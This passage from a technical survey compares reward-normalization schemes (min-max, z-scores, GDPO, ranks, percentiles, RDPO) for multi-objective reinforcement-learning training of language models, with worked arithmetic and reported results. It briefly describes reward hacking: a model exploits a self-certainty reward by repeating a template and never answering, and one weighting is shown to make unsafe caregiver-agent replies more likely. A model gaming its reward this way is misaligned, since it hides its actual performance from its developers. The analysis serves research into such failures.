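Methods that let a user steer a finished model also use the endpoints. *Rewards-in-Context* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) scores every response in a dataset with each reward model, writes the scores into the prompt with a marker before each one, and fine-tunes a language model to produce the response from that extended prompt. It keeps the bad responses in the data because the model can learn from them what low scores look like. When a user later puts high scores in the prompt, the model should write a high-scoring response.

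A user usually has weights in mind, such as 30% for harmlessness and 70% for helpfulness, so the method must turn weights into target scores. The simplest way runs min-max backwards:

target = w · (r_max − r_min) + r_min.

A weight of 0 sets the target at the lowest score, and a weight of 1 sets it at the highest. With two objectives weighted 50/50, the target is halfway up both scales, even if the model could score much higher on both.

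To find a better rule, Yang and colleagues maximize the weighted sum of the model's scores, each rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. To limit how high the scores can be together, they require the p-th powers of the rescaled scores to add up to at most 1. With p = 2, the solution sets each rescaled score to its weight divided by the square root of the sum of the squared weights. As p grows towards infinity, this constraint no longer limits the scores jointly, and the solution is the maximum on every objective whatever the weights are. They therefore adjust this case by hand. With N objectives, any objective with a weight w of at least 1/N gets r_max as its target, and any other gets N·w·(r_max − r_min) + r_min.

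With two objectives and endpoints of −4 and +4, the three rules give these targets for one of them:

| Weight on the objective | Linear rule | p = 2 | Adjusted p = ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −3.2 | −3.1 | −2.4 |
| 0.3 | −1.6 | −0.8 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.7 | 4.0 |
| 0.7 | 1.6 | 3.4 | 4.0 |

Although the mapping has the form of min-max, the scores in the prompt are z-scores. The researchers subtract the dataset's mean, divide by its standard deviation and round to one decimal place. Their main text defines r_min and r_max as the extremes of the training dataset, but their implementation uses the lowest and highest of 50,000 random draws from a normal distribution, about ±4, so that outliers in the dataset don't affect the targets. Mukherjee and colleagues restate the mapping with minimum and maximum rewards and don't mention the z-scores, so their readers could easily mistake the method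 for plain min-max.

Taking the endpoints from a normal distribution removes the effect of outliers but assumes that every reward has roughly normal scores. If half the responses pass a pass/fail reward and half fail, the only z-scores in the data are −1 and +1, so a target of +4 is outside the range the model was trained on. The endpoints also depend on an arbitrary number of draws, and 100 draws would have given about ±2.5.

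In the experiments, which fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, the p = 2 and adjusted p = ∞ rules gave nearly the same results, and both gave a better Pareto front than the linear rule. The front shows which combinations of scores the model can reach as the weights vary, but it doesn't show that a 50/50 weighting gives the user an even compromise.

There may also be no response that reaches the maximum on both objectives at once. In robot control, for example, no run is both the fastest and the most energy-efficient. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Foundation Pareto Flow Policy for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, still ask for the top normalized score on every objective, but they use a normalization from earlier work that depends on the user's weights. Each run in their training data has a set of preference weights, so the minimum and maximum for each objective can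 come from runs with similar weights. If the user puts most of the weight on energy, a speed score of 1 means the speed of the fastest energy-efficient run, which the robot can reach. But the same score then means a different speed at each setting of the weights, so scores can't be used to compare runs made under different weights.

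## Z-score normalization and the choice of comparison set

Z-score normalization replaces a score with its distance from the average, counted in standard deviations:

z(r) = (r − mean) / standard deviation.

An average response gets a z-score of 0, and a response one standard deviation better gets 1. As with min-max, rescaling or shifting all of a model's scores doesn't change the normalized scores. Unlike min-max, the z-score also equalizes influence when the score distributions have different shapes, because every reward's z-scores have a standard deviation of 1 over the comparison set. Each reward's effective weight therefore equals its nominal weight, but only over that set.

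Z-scoring is also less sensitive to outliers than min-max when the comparison set is large. In the earlier example of six helpfulness scores, the outlier of 25 shrinks the differences among the other five to about a sixth of their former size under both methods. If the set instead holds 100 scores at each whole number from 1 to 5, plus a single 25, min-max still shrinks the differences to a sixth of their former size, but z-scoring shrinks them only to about 82%.

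The developer can draw the comparison set from a fixed dataset, from the starting policy, from recent training batches, or from the responses to a single prompt. The formula stays the same, but the choice can greatly change the trade-off between the rewards.

### Statistics pooled over many prompts

A fixed dataset is the simplest source for the mean and standard deviation, and *Rewards-in-Context* uses one. But the dataset's responses may come from other models, and their scores on a given reward may vary more or less than those of the policy's own responses. As with min-max over a dataset, the pooled standard deviation also includes differences between prompts, which reduces the influence of a reward whose scores vary mainly from prompt to prompt. The Nemotron reward model described earlier, for example, would have about a third less influence than its nominal weight suggests.

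Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Quark Medical Alignment*, took the statistics from the starting policy instead. They trained a model at Alibaba to answer medical questions, using 0-or-1 checks alongside reward models with unbounded scores. Before reward training began, they sampled the starting model's responses to a set of validation questions and computed each reward's mean and standard deviation. They kept these fixed throughout training and clipped any z-score beyond a limit such as ±5.

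Xu and colleagues froze the statistics because the policy changes quickly early in training. If the mean and standard deviation were computed from its current responses, the same response could earn a different reward from one step to the next. GRPO subtracts the group average, so a drifting mean cancels out unless clipping takes effect, but a drifting standard deviation still matters because it acts as a changing weight on that reward model. Xu and colleagues' ablations vary the weighting scheme but always keep the statistics frozen, so they don't test whether freezing helps. The best evidence that it does is the translation experiment of Ichihara and colleagues, in which fixed statistics were enough to stop readability from dominating.

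Freezing the mean and standard deviation can increase a reward's effective weight during training if few responses earn it at first. Suppose 1% of the starting policy's responses pass a check. The standard deviation of the pass/fail score is about 0.1, so a pass gets a z-score of nearly 10, which clipping reduces to 5, and a fail gets −0.1. While passes remain that rare, the clipped scores have a standard deviation of about 0.5. Once half the responses pass, it is about 2.5. The check's effective weight has then grown fivefold, although its nominal weight is unchanged.

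Running statistics avoid this by updating the mean and standard deviation from recent batches. As passes become common, the standard deviation rises, so the check's influence stays near its nominal weight. The drawback is that the same raw score can have different normalized values at different points in training.

### Normalizing before the sum

The comparison set can also be the group of responses that GRPO samples for one prompt. This removes differences between prompts, and the developer needs no extra data. Ordinary GRPO sums the rewards first and then z-scores the totals. NVIDIA researchers reversed the order in *GDPO*, short for Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization. Their method works as follows:

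1. Sample G responses to each prompt and score them with every reward.
2. For each prompt, z-score each reward separately over the G responses.
3. Multiply each z-score by its reward's nominal weight and add the results for each response.
4. Subtract the average of these totals over the whole training batch, and divide by their standard deviation over the batch.

The GDPO paper compares ordinary GRPO with GDPO using two responses and two binary rewards, so that each response has a total of 0, 1 or 2. GRPO gives the responses advantages of −0.71 and +0.71 whether the totals are 0 and 1 or 0 and 2, although in the second case the better response wins on both rewards. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) also points out that, with only two responses, dividing by the standard deviation keeps only the sign of the difference. GDPO gives ±0.71 when the responses differ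 on one reward and ±1.41 when the same response wins on both.

The NVIDIA researchers call the first result a collapse of the training signal. They count the distinct advantage values each method can produce, and GDPO produces many more. But the two-response example is weak evidence about scale, because leaving out the division by the standard deviation also separates the cases, with advantages of ±0.5 and ±1.

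Writing out GDPO's total for response j shows what the new order does:

total(j) = (w1/σ1)·(r1(j) − mean1) + ... + (wK/σK)·(rK(j) − meanK).

A weighted sum of z-scores is a weighted sum of raw rewards, with weights w/σ that the method recomputes for each prompt. It has more distinct values than the raw sum mainly because these weights are rarely round numbers. Raw sums of binary rewards often tie, and unequal weights such as 1 and 0.9 would also break many of the ties.

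Normalizing each reward separately, as GDPO does, can still leave responses tied. *GDPO* gives an example with three responses, in which the first reward is (1, 1, 0) and the second is (0, 0, 1). The totals are all 1, so GRPO learns nothing, and the paper claims that GDPO would give non-zero advantages. Each reward's z-scores are non-zero, but the second reward is one minus the first, so its z-scores are the negatives of the first's, and at equal weights they add up to zero for every response. A lay summary of *GDPO* for the ICML 2026 conference describes a similar case, in which GRPO gives the same score to an accurate but wordy response and a brief but wrong one. If those two are the whole group, GDPO also scores them the same.

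Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026), in *BalCapRL*, extend the collapse argument to continuous rewards for image captions. They prove that when the other responses in the group are held fixed, GRPO's advantage for a response depends only on its total reward, so two captions with equal totals get the same advantage. A weighted sum is meant to treat such captions alike, so this is a problem only if mismatched raw scales give the rewards weights the developer didn't intend.

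GDPO's weights depend on how rare each success is within the group. Suppose that, of four responses, only the first is correct and only the second and third have the right format. The totals are 1, 1, 1 and 0, so ordinary GRPO gives the first three the same advantage. GDPO's totals before the batch step are 0.63, 0.37, 0.37 and −1.37. The correct response ranks first because correctness is rarer here than good formatting. If two responses had been correct and only one well formatted, the well-formatted one would have ranked first.

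The batch step doesn't change these proportions. Every group's totals already average zero, so the step just divides the whole update by one number, which keeps the update from growing as the developer adds rewards. Some of the NVIDIA researchers' runs failed to converge without this step.

### Results in training

The researchers first trained Qwen2.5-Instruct models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters to call software tools. One reward, from −3 to 3, scored whether the model called the right tools with the right inputs, and the other, 0 or 1, checked the output format. Each question got four responses, and training ran for 100 steps. These are the averages over five training runs on a public tool-calling benchmark:

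| Model and training | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion, untrained | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| 1.5 billion, GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| 1.5 billion, GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |
| 3 billion, untrained | 31.9% | 58.4% |
| 3 billion, GRPO | 39.2% | 81.6% |
| 3 billion, GDPO | 40.9% | 82.2% |

They also trained the smaller model with GRPO without dividing by the group's spread. Its accuracy was 29.3%, and its format was never correct. The format reward's range is a sixth of the correctness reward's, which may explain this. When all four responses call the tools equally well and differ only in format, the division makes that small difference as large as a difference in correctness would be, so ordinary GRPO still learns from it.

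For mathematics they used a reward for the correct final answer and one for staying within 4,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). They trained three models for 500 steps with 16 responses per problem. The table shows accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a competition exam, followed by the share of responses over the limit:

| Model | Untrained | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, 1.5 billion | 29.8% / 91.5% | 23.1% / 10.8% | 29.4% / 6.5% |
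| DeepSeek-R1, 7 billion | 55.4% / 85.6% | 50.2% / 2.1% | 53.1% / 0.2% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 63.7% / 71.3% | 54.6% / 2.5% | 56.9% / 0.1% |

Both methods taught the models to be brief, but the models trained with GDPO lost less accuracy. However, the AIME has only 30 problems a year, so the two- and three-point gaps for the two larger models amount to less than one problem. On the four other mathematics benchmarks, each of these models had GRPO and GDPO scores within a point of each other, and GRPO was sometimes ahead. The benefit is clearer for the smallest model, which scored 0.5 to 6.3 points higher with GDPO on all five benchmarks.

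The coding experiment trained the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on 24,000 problems for 400 steps. With two rewards, one for the share of tests passed and one for length, GDPO's pass rates were 1.1 to 3.3 points higher than GRPO's across four benchmarks, at similar lengths. With a third reward for code that runs without errors, the two methods' pass rates were almost the same, but GDPO's rate of overlong responses was 2.7 to 4.1 points lower and its rate of programs with bugs was 0.7 to 2.0 points lower.

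These gains reflect both scale and how far each method moves the policy on each prompt. An ablation in *Two is better than one* changes only whether the rewards are normalized before or after they are summed. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on mathematics problems without answer keys, using two rewards that come from the model itself. Agreement is the share of seven sampled responses that reach the same answer, and self-certainty measures how confidently the model predicts each next token. At step 280, accuracy on GSM8K (a set of school mathematics problems) was 67.2% when the researchers normalized each reward first and 46.5% when they summed first. Self-certainty contributed 10 to 20 times as much to the update as agreement under the raw sum, while the two contributions were of the same order under separate normalization.

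As with Japanese readability, the model could exploit the wider reward. When trained on self-certainty alone, it learned to repeat a short template about solving the problem step by step and never gave an answer. With separately normalized rewards, the model still degenerated around step 240 unless the researchers added a penalty on the small fraction of tokens that contributed most to its overconfidence. Both arms of the ablation included this penalty.

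Most tests of GDPO use checks and formulas as rewards, but *Arena-T2I Hard* includes a learned reward model. The researchers trained FLUX.1-dev, an image generator, on the preference reward and the faithfulness checklist mentioned earlier. Training on either reward alone lowered the other. Training on both with GDPO raised both, and it raised faithfulness by more than the 6.8% gained from training on faithfulness alone for the same number of steps.

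Other teams report more modest gains from GDPO. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (Chen, van Krieken and colleagues, 2026) found it about 2% more accurate than GRPO on average for questions about images. In the coding test of Hu and colleagues, GDPO clearly beat GRPO only at the largest model size, and their own method, which keeps the raw proportions between the rewards, scored 1.0 to 2.6 points above GDPO at every size. The size of the update on each prompt seems to have mattered more there than the relative scale of the rewards. Each team was testing a method that it had proposed or adopted.

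### When one reward is much easier than another

Even when the rewards are on the same scale, their nominal weights may not control what the policy prioritizes. In the mathematics experiments, both methods reached a nearly perfect length score within about 100 steps, while accuracy dropped. The NVIDIA researchers then tried to make the 7-billion-parameter model favor accuracy by keeping the weight on correctness at 1 and lowering the weight on length from 1 to 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. The share of overlong AIME responses moved by at most 1.3 points at 0.75 and 0.5, and clearly rose only at 0.25.

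They attribute this to the difference in difficulty between the two rewards, but the arithmetic of z-scores suggests a more specific reason. If only one response among 16 is too long, its z-score for length is −3.9. Suppose half the responses are correct, so that correctness contributes +1 or −1. At a length weight of 0.5, the overlong response gets 1 − 1.94 = −0.94 if it is correct, and a short wrong one gets −1 + 0.13 = −0.87, so training slightly favors the wrong answer. At a weight of 0.25, the totals are +0.03 and −0.94, and training favors the correct answer. Ordinary GRPO has a related problem when the responses in a group are all right or all wrong and differ only in length, because dividing by the group's spread cancels the weight on length.

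As a remedy, the researchers made the easy reward conditional on the hard one, so that a response earned the length reward only if it was also correct. These are the results on the AIME for the same model, which scored 55.4% before training:

| Length reward | GRPO accuracy | GRPO overlong | GDPO accuracy | GDPO overlong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional | 50.2% | 2.1% | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| Only if correct | 53.3% | 29.2% | 57.7% | 12.3% |

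Of the four trained models, only the one that combined GDPO with the conditional reward beat the untrained model's accuracy. The weights also began to work as intended. Lowering the weight on the conditional reward from 1 to 0.25 steadily raised the share of overlong responses.

The general rule counts reward k only where reward l reaches some threshold. It suits a case like this one, where nobody wants a short wrong answer. It works much less well for combining two people's rewards, because making Ben's reward conditional on Ana's would count his preferences only among responses she already accepts.

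Xu and colleagues tried adjusting the weights during training instead, with two schemes that used the same frozen z-scores. The first kept every reward's share of the total equal. Formatting scores rose quickly, so the scheme cut the formatting weight and raised the weights on harder objectives. The model then forgot the formatting, the scheme raised the formatting weight again, and the scores oscillated. The second scheme gave up equal shares. It raised a reward's weight while that reward's score was below a target, and also adjusted the weights for low confidence and for overlap with other rewards. Physicians compared the two models blind on 100 difficult cases. They preferred the second model in 32 cases and the first in 15, and counted 9 severe errors from the second and 21 from the first.

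### Rare successes and tiny differences

The z-score of −3.9 for a lone overlong response comes from a general formula. If one response among G passes a binary check, the mean is 1/G and the variance is (1/G)(1 − 1/G). The success therefore scores

(1 − 1/G) / √((1/G)(1 − 1/G)) = √(G − 1),

which is 1.7 for 4 responses, 3.9 for 16 and 7.9 for 64. (Many programs estimate the standard deviation by dividing by G − 1 instead of G, which gives 3.75 for 16.) Each failure scores −1/√(G − 1), or −0.26 for 16. In a group of 16, the one response that passes the check outranks a response that fails it but is one standard deviation above average on each of three other rewards.

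A large push toward a rare success may be right if the success is real, but it is risky if the success is a fluke or the check is wrong. *TRiMS* (2026) trained a model to reason more briefly and cut off long responses, which made correct answers rare. The paper points out that the squared advantages in any group with both successes and failures add up to the group size G, so a group with one success moves the policy as strongly as an evenly split one. This made training unstable, so *TRiMS* kept the group's own mean but divided by the standard deviation over the whole batch. If half the responses in the batch are correct, a lone success among 16 then scores 1.9 instead of 3.9.

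When every response passes, the standard deviation is zero and the check gives no signal. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) calculates the effect of adding made-up failures to such a group. For the same 16 real successes, each success has an advantage of 0.24 with one made-up failure, 0.98 with 16, and 3.2 with 160. The advantage grows even though only the comparison set has changed. The researchers warn that larger advantages obtained this way do not lead to better performance.

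When rewards barely vary, z-scoring stretches tiny differences to the same scale as large ones, even when they are mostly noise, as min-max does within a group. Chen and colleagues rely on the small constant in the denominator to stabilize nearly constant rewards. But *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (2026) uses a typical value of 0.0001, which shrinks the z-scores by only 1% when the standard deviation is 0.01.

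Several 2026 papers describe the damage a small spread does in GRPO, which z-scores the total reward. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves a lower limit on the error of the update for a prompt. The limit is inversely proportional to the variance of the rewards, so halving their standard deviation quadruples it. *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (2026) reports occasional sharp spikes in the update when the group's standard deviation is close to zero, and sets a minimum value for it. In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026), agents received a small extra reward on top of the reward for success. When every attempt in a group failed, the extra reward supplied almost all the differences between them. Dividing by the standard deviation then enlarged those differences and cancelled the coefficient meant to keep the extra reward small. With three coefficients spanning a tenfold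 range, the largest advantages were between 7 and 9 each time, and all three runs collapsed.

GDPO applies the weights after z-scoring, so they do not cancel in this way. But it z-scores each reward separately, so a nearly constant reward gets its full weight even on prompts where the other rewards vary a lot. Ordinary GRPO would give such a reward almost no influence on those prompts.

### What per-prompt normalization discards

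Group z-scoring also removes real differences in how widely scores spread from prompt to prompt. If a reward model's scores spread over several points on a medical question and over a tenth of a point on a birthday greeting, it gives the model equal influence on both. Frozen or running statistics keep the difference because they divide the model's scores by the same number on every prompt. Dividing by the batch's standard deviation, as in *TRiMS*, would also keep it if done separately for each reward.

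Dividing by the group's standard deviation can change where training ends up as well as how fast it gets there. In *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, the researchers gave a 9-billion-parameter model a bonus for diverse answers and calculated how much probability the trained policy should put on the best answer. The division changed that probability by up to 0.19, and the trained models came within 0.01 of the prediction. The researchers chose not to divide. Their test concerns the total reward, but GDPO's divisors also depend on which responses are in the group.

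Other critics of GDPO object to how it divides influence among the rewards. *Make Sparse Rewards Count* (2026) shows that the sum of a reward's squared advantages over a batch is proportional to the share of groups in which that reward varies. A safety reward that varies for 5% of prompts therefore has a sum one-twentieth as large as that of a reward that varies for all of them. This gives safety too little influence if the check is too crude to distinguish between responses to the other 95% of prompts, but if those responses really are equally safe, there is nothing to learn about safety from them.

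*Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* points out that GDPO also leaves rewards correlated, so overlapping rewards still get extra influence, as in the dean example.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a training handbook, argues that GDPO gives minor rewards too much influence. Its team tried four variants on their own task, and none beat their baseline, which gave the minor rewards only when the answer was correct. The handbook attributes the failure of the first variant, which normalized five rewards separately, to dilution of the correctness signal. This is weak evidence against GDPO in general, since it comes from one team's logs and one of the four runs ended when the machine ran out of memory. The diagnosis is still plausible, because correctness gets only a fifth of the nominal weight when five rewards are weighted equally.

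*Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026) raises a similar objection for caregiver agents, where GDPO treats safety as one of five normalized rewards. With the paper's group size of ten, the only unsafe response in a group gets about −3 for safety. If it is 0.8 standard deviations above average on each of the other four rewards, its total is about +0.2. The group's average is zero, so training makes the unsafe response more likely.

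## Quantile and rank normalization

Min-max and z-score normalization rescale a model's scores linearly, so one extreme score still compresses the rest into a narrow range. Quantile normalization avoids this by keeping only each score's rank within a comparison set.

The simplest variant ranks the responses sampled for one prompt and spaces the ranks evenly, for example from −1 for the worst to 1 for the best. Another variant replaces each score with its percentile, the share of a fixed policy's responses to the same prompt that score no higher. Ranks or percentiles can also be mapped onto a standard normal distribution. A response at the 84th percentile then gets about 1, because about 84% of that distribution lies below 1.

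The table applies each rule to four responses that score 0, 1, 2 and 100. The percentile row uses ten responses from the fixed policy, which scored 0, 1, 2, ..., 9. The last row places the four responses at percentiles 12.5, 37.5, 62.5 and 87.5.

| Rule | 0 | 1 | 2 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Min-max | 0 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 1 |
| Z-score | −0.60 | −0.58 | −0.55 | 1.73 |
| Rank in the group | −1 | −0.33 | 0.33 | 1 |
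| Percentile under a fixed policy | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1 |
| Rank mapped onto a normal curve | −1.15 | −0.32 | 0.32 | 1.15 |

Z-scores preserve the last response's large lead and almost erase the differences among the other three. Ranks make every step equal. Mapping the ranks to a normal curve makes the two outer steps somewhat larger than the middle one. The percentile under a fixed policy measures how rare a score is for that policy. The step from 2 to 100 becomes 0.7 because seven of the ten reference responses score between them, but a score of 9 would get the same percentile as 100.

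### What ranks keep and lose

Applying an increasing function to a reward model's scores doesn't change their ranks. For example, the exponential that the ByteDance team applied to its click scores changes their min-max values and z-scores, but not which list scores highest. Converting scores to ranks therefore removes differences in the shape of two reward models' score distributions as well as in their units. If no responses tie, every reward model also contributes the same set of values for every prompt, so effective weights equal nominal weights.

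Ranks discard strength of preference. Scores of 0, 98, 99 and 100 get the same ranks as 0, 1, 2 and 100, although the first set has three responses of nearly equal quality and the second has only one good response. *HumorGen* (2026), which trains a model to write jokes, initially kept z-scores for this reason. Its scores come from contests between jokes, and a few jokes scored far above the rest, which left the median z-score at −0.48. Clipping the top two scores before z-scoring did not remove the skew, while converting the scores to ranks moved the median to 0.

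Rank normalization discards the sizes of the gaps between scores. How much this matters depends on how far one trusts those gaps, which reflect training length and regularization as well as the annotators' choices. Ranks don't protect against noise, though, because the scaled ranks still run from −1 to 1 even if all the scores differ by only a millionth.

How ties are ranked can matter a lot for pass-or-fail checks. Suppose eight of 16 responses pass. If a program sorts the scores and assigns ranks in order, the first and last of the eight passing responses get values 0.93 apart, although they did equally well. Giving tied responses their average rank avoids this. A pass then scores 1.07 more than a fail, however many responses pass, so normalization only shifts and rescales the check. The standard deviation of the normalized check is 0.53 when half the responses pass and 0.26 when only one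 does, compared with 0.61 for a reward without ties. A rare success therefore has less influence under average ranks, whereas a z-score gives it an advantage of 3.9.

Ranks within a group also depend on which other responses the policy sampled. Suppose Ana ranks response a first and b second, and Ben does the reverse. Adding up the ranks, as the Borda count does in voting, gives a tie. The policy then samples a third response, c, which Ana ranks between the two and Ben ranks last. Now a has ranks of 1 and 2, and b has ranks of 3 and 1, so a wins even though neither Ana nor Ben has changed their opinion of a or b. Z-scores and min-max have a similar weakness, because a new response can change the spread they divide by.

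*Absolute Ranking* (Jing and Liu, 2024) gives a larger example from the testing of optimization algorithms, programs that search for the lowest value of a function. Algorithm B beats algorithm A on 400 of 500 problems. When only these two are ranked, B has the better average rank, 1.2 against 1.8. When 99 algorithms are ranked, A has the better average, 79.4 against 98.2, because the added algorithms fall between A and B on the 100 problems that A wins. Jing and Liu propose ranking against all possible algorithms, which a developer can approximate by sampling, so that adding a competitor doesn't change the existing ranks.

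### Training on ranks

In *GOPO*, Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested ranks against z-scores with a single reward model. They replaced GRPO's z-scores with evenly spaced values, from 2 for the best response to −2 for the worst. They trained Qwen3 models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters with eight responses per prompt, and GPT-5 compared the two methods' outputs after the same number of training steps.

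For the largest model, the rank version won 52% to 61% of comparisons on summaries and 46% to 59% on chat, depending on the step and the randomness allowed in the outputs. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the final win rates on summaries were close to even, at 49% to 54%. The rank version reached GRPO's best validation reward in about half as many steps.

The speed may come partly from the size of the advantages, not only from the use of ranks. With eight responses, the average squared advantage is 1.71 for rank values from 2 to −2, and 1 for z-scores. Choi and colleagues prove that the random part of the update grows in proportion to this average, and they link the larger updates to faster movement away from the reference policy. Rank values from 1.53 to −1.53 would have matched the size of the z-scores and separated the effect of ranking from the effect of size.

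*RankBuffer* (2026) combines ranks with a second reward. It maps each response's rank to a value between −1 and 1, adds a coefficient times a check for the required output format, and z-scores the total. Because the ranks have the same spread on every prompt, the coefficient is easier to choose than with raw scores. The format check's influence still varies with the number of responses that pass it.

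### Percentiles under a fixed policy

Percentiles under the reference policy don't depend on the sampled group, and several methods use them as the training signal. *BOND* (2024) trains a model to imitate the best of N responses from its reference policy. To estimate a response's percentile, it samples other responses from that policy and counts how many score no higher than it does. A limited number of samples worked well in its experiments.

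In *InfAlign*, Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2024) define a similar quantity, the chance that a response beats one drawn from the reference policy, with a tie counting as half a win. They prove that, without ties, its distribution over the reference policy's responses doesn't depend on the reward model or the policy. Training directly on this win chance matched the best existing methods on ordinary win rate and improved on them for helpfulness and harmlessness. A further transformation, designed for systems that pick among several outputs, raised win rates by 3% to 8% in that setting.

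Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, use percentiles to solve a different problem. The exact solution for the optimal policy has a normalizing constant, which is the average of exp(reward / β) over the reference policy's responses. A few very high rewards dominate that average. For normally distributed rewards and β = 0.1, the researchers calculate that a usable estimate would need about 10⁴⁰ samples. Percentiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the constant is simply

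β · (exp(1/β) − 1).

The method can then calculate a target probability for each response separately and train the policy towards it, without needing pairs of responses. At β = 0.1, training raises a response's probability only if it scores above about 77% of the reference policy's responses. At β = 0.01, the threshold is about 95%. These thresholds are the same for every reward model, so developers can compare values of β across tasks, which they can't do with raw scores.

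They compared the method with three others that also learn from a fixed dataset (DPO, SimPO and REBEL), training 225 models with each. On AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark, these are the win rates after a correction for length:

| Starting model and dataset | Percentile method | DPO | SimPO | REBEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, Magpie-Air | 50.6% | 47.7% | 49.2% | 46.3% |
| Llama 8B, UltraFeedback | 49.8% | 39.4% | 47.0% | 39.5% |
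| Mistral 7B, Magpie-Air | 44.4% | 42.1% | 44.0% | 40.7% |
| Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback | 38.8% | 38.8% | 38.8% | 31.5% |

The percentile method also did best on programming problems, where its solutions passed 32.7% of the tests on average, against 30.2% for DPO. But the methods differ in their training objectives as well as their reward signals, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the percentile. The percentiles were very coarse. The best models on Magpie-Air used a single reference response per prompt, so the percentile could only be 0 or 1, and the best models on UltraFeedback used three.

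More reference responses helped when the training responses came from the reference policy, but helped little on Magpie-Air, whose responses come from a stronger model and mostly score near the top of the reference distribution. Matrenok and colleagues acknowledge that percentiles become less informative once the policy greatly improves on its reference. *Evaluating the Performance of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Jordan, Chandak and colleagues, 2020) describes an extreme case, in which researchers measured algorithms against randomly chosen policies. Most random policies do so badly that every algorithm's score is close to 1.

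Matrenok and colleagues suggest updating the reference policy and training again. With several rewards, the update would also change the trade-off between them. For example, if every response already beats the old reference policy on brevity, brevity has no influence until the developer updates the reference. Neither Matrenok and colleagues nor Balashankar and colleagues tested a weighted sum of percentiles from several reward models.

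### RDPO's quantile step

A team at Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, did use a quantile rule to combine several rewards. Bai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective and Mixed-Reward Reinforcement Learning via Reward-Decorrelated Policy Optimization*, call the method RDPO. For each prompt and each reward, it works as follows:

1. Sort the responses by score.
2. Measure the gap between each pair of neighbours as ln(1 + difference / (c·s)). Here s is the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles of that reward over the whole batch, and c is a constant that the developer chooses.
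3. Divide the gaps by their sum and place the responses between 0 and 1, at distances proportional to the gaps.
4. Map each position onto a normal curve.

The logarithm leaves small gaps almost unchanged and compresses large ones. For the scores 0, 1, 2 and 100, with c·s = 1, the gaps of 1, 1 and 98 become 0.69, 0.69 and 4.60. Bai and colleagues don't say where they place the lowest and highest responses, but the positions can't be 0 and 1, because the normal curve would map those to infinite values. If they are placed at 0.125 and 0.875, the four final values are −1.15, −0.80, −0.53 and 1.15. The last response is still well above the other three, which remain distinguishable.

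Because the rule uses the size of the gaps, applying an exponential to a reward changes its output, though it wouldn't change the ranks. Shifting or rescaling the reward changes neither. The rule divides the gaps by their sum, so, like ranks, it stretches tiny, noisy differences over the whole range.

Bai and colleagues use two diagnostics to compare this step with the z-scores of GDPO. The largest share is the largest response's share of the total absolute advantage in a group. Effective participation is 1 / (G · Σp²), where p is each response's share and G is the number of responses. It equals 1 when all the shares are equal and 1/G when one response has the whole total. For the four scores above, z-scores give a largest share of 50% and a participation of 0.75, and RDPO's rule gives 32% and 0.92. In training, the quantile step lowered the largest share and raised participation on all four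 types of task.

These diagnostics measure evenness, which isn't always desirable. A pass-or-fail check has only one nonzero gap between sorted scores, so all the failures share the lowest position and all the passes share the highest. If those two positions are symmetric, every response gets an advantage of the same size, and both diagnostics are automatically perfect. With z-scores, a lone success among 16 responses gets half the total absolute advantage, which may be useful if the success is real.

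### Which results isolate the quantile step

The researchers first trained a smaller model of the same family as LongCat-Flash, Meituan's large language model, on mathematics, coding, instruction following and writing. The table shows five of their seven tests, including two sets of chat prompts, one hard and one creative:

| Training | Instructions (IFEval) | AIME 2024 | Hard prompts | Creative prompts | Coding (HumanEval+) |
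|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.6 | 59.6 | 12.9 | 30.1 | 82.9 |
| GRPO on the raw sum | 76.5 | 60.2 | 13.3 | 26.1 | 82.9 |
| GDPO | 78.6 | 58.5 | 14.0 | 24.0 | 83.5 |
| Quantile step only | 81.7 | 59.7 | 12.3 | 27.5 | 85.4 |
| Whitening only | 81.3 | 60.3 | 13.8 | 25.2 | 84.2 |
| Both (RDPO) | 83.6 | 60.4 | 14.4 | 21.5 | 85.4 |

Compared with GDPO, the quantile step alone gained 3.1 points on instructions, 3.5 on creative prompts and 1.8 on coding (three of 164 problems), but lost 1.7 on hard prompts. Without a run using plain ranks, the comparison can't show whether the gains came from the compressed gaps or the normal curve. The researchers report no repeated runs, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

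The experiment on LongCat-Flash compared the full RDPO method only with GRPO on the raw sum. RDPO scored 76.1% against 65.8% on hard prompts, 89.0% against 82.5% on creative prompts and 90.4% against 89.5% on instructions. GRPO was slightly ahead on science questions and on one coding test. Z-scores alone might have produced much of this improvement, since they would also correct the mismatched scales in the raw sum. It is also unclear why the full method had the worst score on creative prompts with the smaller model but the best with the larger one.

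### What whitening does to the weights

After the quantile step, RDPO removes the correlation between rewards by whitening. It keeps a running estimate of Σ, the covariance matrix of the normalized rewards, and multiplies each response's reward vector by Σ^(−1/2). If the estimate is accurate, the resulting components are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1. RDPO adds them with equal weights and normalizes the totals over the batch.

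With two rewards A1 and A2, each with a variance of 1 and a correlation of ρ, the whitened components add up to

(A1 + A2) / √(1 + ρ).

When two rewards have the same spread, whitening changes the size of their total but not their proportions. Three of the four task types in RDPO's training had exactly two rewards, so whitening could change the balance between those rewards only if the quantile step had left them with different spreads.

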